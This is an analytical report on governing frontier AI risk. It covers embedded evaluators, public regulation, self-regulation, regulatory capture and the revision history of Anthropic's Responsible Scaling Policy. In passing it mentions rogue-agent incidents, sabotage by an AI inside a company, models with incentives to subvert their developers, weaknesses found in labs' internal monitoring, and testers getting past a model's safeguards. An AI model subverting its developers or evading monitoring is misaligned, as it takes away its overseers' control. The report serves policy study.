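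Companies' commercial incentive to accept audits depends on audits being credible and cheap, and on customers caring about what the auditor measures. The last condition is doubtful for catastrophic risk. A shop that uses Heron to answer complaints cares whether the model leaks its data, but has little commercial reason to care whether a stranger could use Heron to make a pathogen. Investors and insurers may care more, since a catastrophe could ruin the AI company. Governments could add to the incentive by requiring audits of the models they buy, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

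Employees are another audience. In late July about 1,200 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. In September, days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Lawmakers in both parties responded to his posts, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Amodei and Altman were partly answering their own staff and Congress.

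OpenAI says outside reviews are meant to improve public understanding and "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". It also says the reviews support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In 2026, METR staff found new weaknesses in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company would presumably rather hear about those from METR than from an attacker.

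Developers may also hope to influence later rules. Altman proposed to the UN Security Council that industry and governments create a safety standard together, and Amodei backed the idea. A company with a working review programme can offer it to legislators as a model, including any limits on access it negotiated. The evaluators also want their conditions written into standards and enforced, so each side has a reason to settle its preferred terms early.

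### An evaluator who can be sent away

An evaluator with no legal right of access depends on companies to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits behind the Hugging Face investigation, stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Their statement is better evidence than speculation about motives because it comes from the evaluators themselves and concerns a report that OpenAI had strong reason to care about.

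One reply is that evaluators have been winning better terms without a law. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. The companies in its 2026 pilot had no right to approve its industry-wide report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this as a meaningful improvement. In October Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrow redactions.

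Evaluators can also make it harder for developers to refuse them. If several evaluators insist on the same published terms, a developer can't easily replace a strict one with a lenient one, and if they are allowed to disclose what a company withheld, the public will know that it withheld something. Donations help too. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can risk offending a developer, though it still needs developers to give it access to their models.

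These replies work best for a developer that expects a fairly good report. A developer that expects a terrible one may prefer the embarrassment of refusing, and that is the developer the public most needs someone to inspect. Evaluators' bargaining position was also unusually strong in the autumn of 2026, after that summer's incidents with rogue agents, and it could weaken if a year passes without more of them.

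### Credit for a partial review

A favourable review can also make a developer look safer than anyone has shown it to be. METR wrote *Clarifying METR's auditing role* partly to stop people thinking it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. Embedding evaluators in a company makes this misunderstanding more likely. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

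Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results show much about a model beyond the specific settings in which evaluators test it.

Unearned credit would also stop the unravelling. If customers can't tell a short test from a deep audit, the developer at 4 can pay for the short test and look like the developer at 8. The developer at 8 then has less reason to accept anything deeper.

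Assurance levels are one answer to this, since an AAL-1 label shows that the auditor took a lot on trust. Another is to narrow the conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify particular safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims, including one about whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and will list the questions it couldn't assess. Findings on these claims won't be evidence that OpenAI's protections against biological misuse work, because Apollo isn't examining those protections.

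Although a company can still advertise that independent experts have reviewed its models, careful wording lets a journalist or a rival check what the experts concluded, which outsiders can't do with a company's private assessment of itself. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter accept that this isn't enough, and want developers to also give independent researchers wider access and be more transparent with the public.

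## The case for public authorities setting the rules

An evaluator working inside Heron's developer may discover that the model's biology filters fail, and may even have a contract that allows them to publish the finding. But the evaluator can't fine the company, demand documents that managers want to withhold, or stop the release. People who want public authorities to set the rules think somebody should have these powers.

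Public rules can coexist with company frameworks. In early 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, called the first frameworks a net benefit and wanted to encourage them, but insisted that promises a company makes on its own can't replace public policy.

### What a private promise can't do

The people who would suffer most from a pathogen made with Heron have no say in how much help with biology its developer tolerates. The Federation compares this with climate change, in which no single company's emissions make the sea rise. Other dangerous industries don't get to approve their own products. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that drug companies need the Food and Drug Administration's approval and that Boeing can't certify its own planes.

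Voters can remove a legislator who gets the rules badly wrong, a power they don't have over Heron's safety committee. Elections are still a crude way to give people a say, because voters don't choose biology thresholds themselves and a pathogen could spread to countries whose citizens had no vote on the law.

A company can also rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes a burden. Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, and in 2024 the Federation cited that promise as a costly signal that the company was serious. Anthropic dropped it two years later. Governments also reverse their policies, as President Trump did when he cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI. But a statute is harder to undo, because a legislature has to repeal it in public and a company that finds it inconvenient can't repeal it alone.

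Public authorities can also compel evidence. METR has to ask a developer for documents, whereas the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand them. The FTC is investigating several AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects it to compel executives to testify.

The FTC can also punish some broken promises. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explained in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the agency can treat a company that breaks a public commitment as deceptive. The libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), likes this arrangement because companies keep their flexibility and the government can still punish bad actors.

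The penalty is real, but whether it applies depends on how the company words its promise. The FTC has a case if Heron's developer promises to monitor every internal use of the model and doesn't, but it may struggle to prove anything if the developer promises only "appropriate" monitoring. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer word. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, a former government negotiator complains that the White House accord says what companies "should" do, so nobody can prove they have broken it. The negotiator worked for the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies. By law, that committee's agreements to reduce security risks must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

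Vague promises can hurt companies as well. The Cato Institute worries that the accord doesn't specify which agency decides whether a company's controls are "robust" or what the punishment would be, giving the executive branch wide latitude to punish companies it dislikes. Cato still prefers the voluntary approach, but a well-written statute would specify both the agency and the penalty.

Finally, a pledge doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed it. A new developer could skip the cost of safeguards and take customers from companies that pay for them. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a pause had to be enforced with a penalty, which a government can impose on every developer in its territory. Amodei has said that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow down, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. A developer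 abroad could still ignore an American law if it didn't need American customers or suppliers, so governments would also need agreements with each other.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation long before AI companies did. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. In 1989 the main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

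The association's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, much as AI developers choose their own thresholds. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in the office. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled a member.

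King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants at about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of its size and type would normally emit. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models members improved more slowly, but that difference wasn't significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying the programme had made things worse.

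*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants up to 2001 and corrected for the fact that firms chose whether to join the self-regulation program. It estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. Another method gave a much smaller reduction, 0.66 per 100 plants. Accidents resemble an AI catastrophe more than routine pollution does, so critics of self-regulation who cite the pollution studies should cite this one too.

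Perhaps the programme did better on accidents because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, voluntary frameworks may be quite good at preventing failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and worse at preventing harm to people outside the company.

Outside checks didn't clearly solve the pollution problem. The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). King is more optimistic. He writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the industry responded to his study by adding outside verification and a way to discipline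 members, and that his later research seems to show some benefit.

Responsible Care may be an imperfect guide to AI. It had well over 100 member firms, while only twelve AI developers have frameworks, and it is easier to notice and embarrass a laggard in a small group. The American nuclear industry also had a small self-regulation body, which by one account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But a public regulator backed it up. The body twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

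The chemical companies were subject to public rules too. The law required them to report their toxic emissions, and King and Lenox couldn't have done their study without those reports. There is no ten-year public record of AI developers' near misses and failed safeguards, so a similar study of whether safety frameworks work would be very hard to do.

### Whether a government can keep up

City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should try to work out rules for AI, and that the industry should do it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* makes a milder version of this argument, on the grounds that developers know more and that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete.

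Public authorities lack knowledge partly because they lack money and political will. Sanger says the American testing institute plays a minor role, while its British counterpart is far larger and more powerful. British testers were skilled enough to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards but had no power to delay its release.

The speed of AI development is a harder problem, and Tom Wheeler put it first in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023). A legislature could write a broad duty, for instance to prevent a model from giving novices serious help with biological weapons, and leave the methods to an agency that can update them. But if the agency lacks the staff, it will probably let developers fill in the details, as the European and Californian rules already do with thresholds. A more flexible law therefore requires more government expertise to keep companies from writing the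 important parts themselves.

### Regulatory capture

Even a well-staffed agency may end up serving the companies it regulates. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a good law that companies helped to write doesn't count. In the classic theory, from 1971, established companies seek strict rules, such as licences, to keep out new competitors. Later versions also cover companies that weaken rules or prevent them.

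Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The team didn't approach anyone working for a general-purpose AI developer at the time.

In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Companies do this when they warn that regulation would let China win an AI race. They can also do it by publishing a safety framework, which shows legislators what a rule might look like. One think-tank executive thought announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments essentially set the agenda for regulation.

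Advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Experts in nine interviews described companies controlling information by withholding facts about their models or publicising only flattering examples. Ten interviews covered academic capture, which is possible because university researchers often need companies' money and computing power.

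The experts disagreed about how much it matters that staff move between government and industry. Two of them cited Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Some didn't see such moves as a major problem yet. Others expected more moves once rules exist, because the officials who write the first rules will be valuable to the companies that have to follow them.

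Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The sample was small and not random, so the counts reflect what some informed people worried about in early 2024. They don't measure how often lobbying or agenda-setting changed a law.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limit. In 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits, it found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of capture. One of the most common patterns was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But that claim is sometimes true, and by Wei and colleagues' definition, capture happens only when a company gets a policy that harms the public.

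Opponents of regulation use the theory of capture too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know little about AI will ask the dominant companies for advice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central regulator would also hear from lawyers, media companies, universities and others whose income AI threatens. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warns that AI companies could use safety concerns to get rules that work as a "moat" against competitors.

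A law could be too weak and still protect large developers from competition. If it required only what the largest developers already do, it would cost them almost nothing and make nobody safer, but a start-up would have to hire a compliance department. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this kind of law.

These are good reasons to be careful about how a regulator works, but not to prefer private checking, because companies can influence auditors too. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for auditors and researchers, and better access for civil society groups. They also suggest stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, though these could make it harder for an agency to hire people who understand AI.

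### Company frameworks as drafts for a law

Some supporters of voluntary frameworks see them as preparation for legislation. Companies can test a threshold, find that nobody can measure it, and replace it before a legislature makes it mandatory. The White House accord leaves room for such a law. The Federation of American Scientists also thought that developers had to be the first to measure catastrophic risk, since nobody had a standard method.

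Critics worry that legislators will never pass the law because, as the Federation warned, they may feel less urgency if companies look responsible. City Journal quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". The history of the White House pledges gives some support to this worry. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the government knew voluntary pledges wouldn't be enough, which is why Biden followed up with an executive order. Trump cancelled the order, and in 2026 he and the companies signed another voluntary pledge.

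If a law is eventually passed, whoever wrote the draft has an early advantage in shaping it. An executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before a legislative proposal exists may matter most, because it largely determines the proposal's content. The Cato Institute concedes that smaller companies are not represented at that stage either.

Wheeler suggests a compromise in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). AI executives had proposed a common standards system to the leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Wheeler wants the leaders to accept the proposal if governments and civil society help draft the standards and the standards are enforceable. This would use the companies' knowledge without letting them decide alone, provided the officials involved understand the technology well enough to disagree with them.

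## How a company writes, approves and changes its own framework

A company that writes its own safety rules may make them weaker than outsiders would, or it may only make them more practical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good case for examining the difference because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and keeps a changelog, so anyone can compare an old rule with its replacement. The ninth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in mid-November the newest entry on the company's policy page was still a Risk Report from August.

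### Who proposes and who approves

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders have no formal role. They may not see a new version until it takes effect, since Anthropic only has to publish it by that day.

Anthropic follows a different process for its Risk Reports, in which it describes its models' risks and its reasons for going ahead. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues look for gaps in it, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

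| Decision | Who drafts or proposes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Trust |
| An ordinary Risk Report | Staff experts | Chief executive and officer |
| A Risk Report that depends heavily on marginal risk | Staff experts | Chief executive, officer, board and Trust |
| The choice of an external reviewer | Anthropic, in consultation with the board | Trust |

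Suppose Heron's developer had adopted Anthropic's policy and found that Heron could help someone make a pathogen. If the developer argued that its filters had reduced the risk enough, two executives could approve the report. If it argued that a rival's model offers the same help anyway, the board and the Trust would also have to approve. The extra approval is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will easily believe the argument about rivals. But it is required only if that argument plays a "major role" in the decision, and the policy doesn't specify who decides that, so the executives could probably avoid the vote by writing more about the filters.

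The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusual combination of jobs: proposing changes to the policy, interpreting its unclear passages, approving releases under it and receiving reports that colleagues have broken it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024.

Anthropic has some checks on the officer. Staff can report violations anonymously and can send their reports to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the reviewers don't assess whether the resulting decisions were safe.

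### The outsiders' template

Outsiders influenced the policy from the start. METR's 2023 introductory post, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, already contained an exception for competition. A developer could continue development without adequate safeguards if it thought other developers' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried every other way to prevent that danger, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

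The first version of Anthropic's framework was stricter than this. According to Williams and Freund, it let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Companies therefore don't always write themselves the easier rule.

The second version widened the exception. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival was even close to passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

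Version 3.4 brings back part of METR's idea. Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. METR had proposed blunter wording, in which the company would tell governments that there was an immediate danger. Karnofsky now thinks that wording was based on overestimates of how clearly tests would reveal a danger and how willing policymakers would be to act.

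His career allows a rough comparison between writing a company's rules from outside and from inside. He helped design the demanding rules as an outsider, started working full time at Anthropic in January 2025, and began pushing to replace them a month later. In 2023, he recalls, he derived goals from an abstract view of what would make the risk low, and he assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't achieve. For the safety roadmap that came with the 2026 rewrite, he and his colleagues asked who would have to do the work and whether those people thought it was feasible.

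The insiders' goals therefore differed from the outsiders'. The outsiders' older goals started from the danger, while the insiders' newer ones start from what the staff can do about it. Why Karnofsky changed his approach is less clear. He says he watched the old policy distort the company's planning. A sceptic could answer that anyone who works at a company becomes more sensitive to its burdens than outsiders are. Both explanations may be true, and either would have led to the same text.

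### Rules that changed as they began to apply

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, disclosed four shortfalls and published version 2.0. In most cases the new version also relaxed or removed the rule the company had not followed.

| Shortfall in the first year | Change in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Staff finished evaluations three days after a three-month deadline | A six-month interval |
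| Staff replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update | Clearer wording |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step | A general duty to match the effort adversaries would make, in place of specifics such as spending 1% of computing power on this work |
| Tests in one domain weren't designed to leave a sixfold buffer before the danger point | An informal estimate in place of the fixed buffer |

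Anthropic gave reasonable grounds for the changes. It said that the three-month deadline led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and that nobody could calculate the sixfold buffer with confidence. It judged that all four lapses had posed minimal risk. It also kept a rule that a fourfold increase in effective computing power triggers a new round of tests, so a much bigger model would have to be tested before six months had passed.

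Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days, then gave itself about ninety more days. An outside author might have allowed a two-week grace period, or required a short test every three months and a thorough one every six. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. The people doing the work could be expected to want more flexibility. However, Anthropic was honest enough to publish the lapses when nobody made it do so, and this comparison would be impossible if it hadn't.

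Anthropic had grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which became stricter as models became more capable. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Version 2.1 of its framework, from March 2025, dropped that promise because, Anthropic said, dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels. The company promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

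*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic couldn't change the policy whenever it liked, and pointed to the approval process. That is accurate, but the process involves only executives, the board and the Trust, so the public has no chance to object. The policy's changelog mentions the dropped promise, but the version 2.1 entry on Anthropic's web page of updates lists what the company added and doesn't mention the promise.

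The next change, in version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, was to a footnote on the standard for protecting model weights from theft at the ASL-3 level. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, and version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May.

Anthropic explained that theft of model weights by insiders mattered little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to prevent. One danger was that an unguarded model would help large numbers of people with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak a likelier route to that than theft, and said few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. Another danger was sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

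This is a reasonable argument about danger, but Karnofsky's account suggests that feasibility was also a problem. He remembers that staff were confused about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to prevent even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. He doesn't connect this with the footnote, but if he is right about the difficulty, the footnote brought the rule into line with what Anthropic could manage by its launch date.

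The dates alone don't prove that the company weakened the standard to pass it. People read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so that is when they find its mistakes. To dispel the suspicion, the company could have asked an outside security expert to assess the change before activating the standard.

### The rewrite of February 2026

The opening lines of Anthropic's policy show its change of purpose. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, the description has been "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

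Anthropic's new policy has two lists for each threshold because the company doesn't want to pause while its rivals continue. The first list contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry exceed its own plans most for models that automate AI research. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and test its models' alignment systematically. It recommends that developers across the industry be able to argue strongly that even a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing their models, and that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, couldn't misuse them. In 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded sophisticated insiders,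 but it covered far less capable models than these would be.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by making the higher safety levels easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined their purpose. The new structure at least lists both what the company plans to do and what it thinks is necessary, so readers can see how far the plans fall short. A company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out the second list.

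Critics think the company broke its word. One of them, commenting on Karnofsky's post, says Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter reports telling them that Anthropic couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers and would change the requirement before it had to meet it, and says they dismissed this. The commenter expected the company's interests to decide what the policy said, and a correct prediction is better evidence for that view than a complaint made afterwards. Williams and Freund point out in the company's favour that it didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

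The rewrite also replaced a threshold that Anthropic was approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling out this capability was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 set a much higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

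Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year by then, so Anthropic can't have invented it in response to Opus 4.6. The company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although the model hadn't crossed the threshold. But Anthropic no longer has to write the affirmative case for later models. Such a case now appears only as a "strong argument" among the recommendations for the industry.

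### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the new policy describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

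Neither promise applies if a close rival has poor safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic can't see. That is probably the usual situation. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. With a rival that close, only the promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards applies, and it doesn't require any delay.

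Karnofsky concedes that this part of the policy is a statement of intentions and doesn't solve the coordination problem. He argues that a company can rarely find out what safeguards its competitors have, so a stricter promise might force it into a costly pause that nobody thought was useful. That explains the weak wording, but evaluators embedded in several developers could provide the "strong evidence" that the second promise requires. Nobody has given them that task yet, and Anthropic would still judge whether the evidence was strong enough.

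### Five months of smaller changes

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The first revision, version 3.1, is the best-documented case of outsiders changing the text. Readers had noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic specified capabilities. It also made explicit that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it.

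Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the Trust regularly. Anthropic gave no reason for the changes in the changelog. Williams and Freund had wanted more outside review and procedural commitments. Anthropic may have made the changes in response, or it may already have been planning them.

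These are real powers, because the Trust can use them without the chief executive's agreement. But a review it requests can be private, and it still can't veto a change to the policy. If the chief executive proposed removing these new powers, the board would only have to consult the Trust before agreeing.

In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons in version 3.3 of its framework. The threshold originally applied to models that give a capable team significant help, with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The damage now only has to be comparable to the pandemic's, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model now has to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists and allow a well-funded team to complete the whole process from design to release, which makes it harder. Anthropic says the new wording better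 matches the threat it is worried about.

It is hard to say whether the May version is stricter overall, and Anthropic still has to judge whether a model qualifies. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi describes the company's method as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". He agrees with its conclusion that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the biology threshold, but wants to know what test result would have changed that conclusion.

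Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy changed who inside the company may read a complete Risk Report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could. Now the company only has to show it to 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change because it was growing quickly and wanted to protect its most sensitive information. But fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important, and the policy relies on employees to raise that concern. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report, as it had already done in its previous one.

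The July version redefined the research threshold again. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In a footnote's example, normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, so a doubled pace would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9), the equivalent of two normal years.

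Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if AI tools are dramatically speeding up research. It wants to identify when AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and a steady pace would suggest that it hasn't yet.

This wording took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it hadn't. The new exclusion probably didn't affect the answer, since Anthropic's overall progress was speeding up. Even so, the company had changed the definition of the threshold only a week before it had to assess whether it had crossed it.

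### After the threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met the research threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic promised further reports and said it was "evaluating the implications".

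The determination makes it possible to compare the old and new policies in practice. Williams and Freund say the 2026 threshold began as the definition of the old policy's highest level of research automation. Karnofsky read the old policy as forcing Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared a model to be at that level. Under the current policy, the company has to do the security and monitoring work it has listed for itself, and report on that work.

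If METR had written the rule in 2023 and Anthropic had been unable to change it, the company would have had to choose in November between pausing and publicly invoking the exception for competition. Anthropic avoided that choice by rewriting the rule. In the policy's history, this is the largest practical effect of the company writing its own rules, although that conclusion depends on Karnofsky's reading of rules that Anthropic never fully defined.

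Anthropic did slow down that month. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports that Amodei said the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training, and denied that any safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The delay suggests that a company will sometimes stop without a rule forcing it to. But Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay, and it can choose differently next time.

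A company with several documents can also choose which one to put a promise in. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls this framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including aggressive biology filters and the delay of an earlier Mythos model. Those examples support his claim that the company makes sacrifices, but they don't explain why it put its stricter language in the voluntary document.

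### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

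The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence about a model and makes recommendations. Management can accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI promises more public disclosure than Anthropic's old exception did. Anthropic now requires more approval, because its board and its Trust must both agree if a decision depends heavily on what rivals are doing. In both companies, the people who would benefit from using the exception also judge whether its conditions are met.

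Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. If a model reaches a warning threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve the response.

All three developers left themselves a way to do less if their rivals did less. METR's template had one too, so company authorship can't fully explain it. But METR wanted a company to declare that its own work was no longer safe, while OpenAI only has to announce that it has changed its requirements. A company's lawyers and investors would strongly prefer the second announcement.

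In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Critics could object to particular sentences before the company had settled on them, whereas readers of Anthropic's policy can usually object only afterwards. Readers will be able to compare the final code with the draft and see whether any objection made a difference.

### What would show that authorship changed the content

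A changelog records the amendments a company adopted, but not the ones the chief executive rejected or any objections from the board or the Trust. If the Trust has ever persuaded Anthropic to drop a change, nobody outside would know. A short public note from the Trust on each new version, stating any disagreements, would be better evidence about authorship than another redline.

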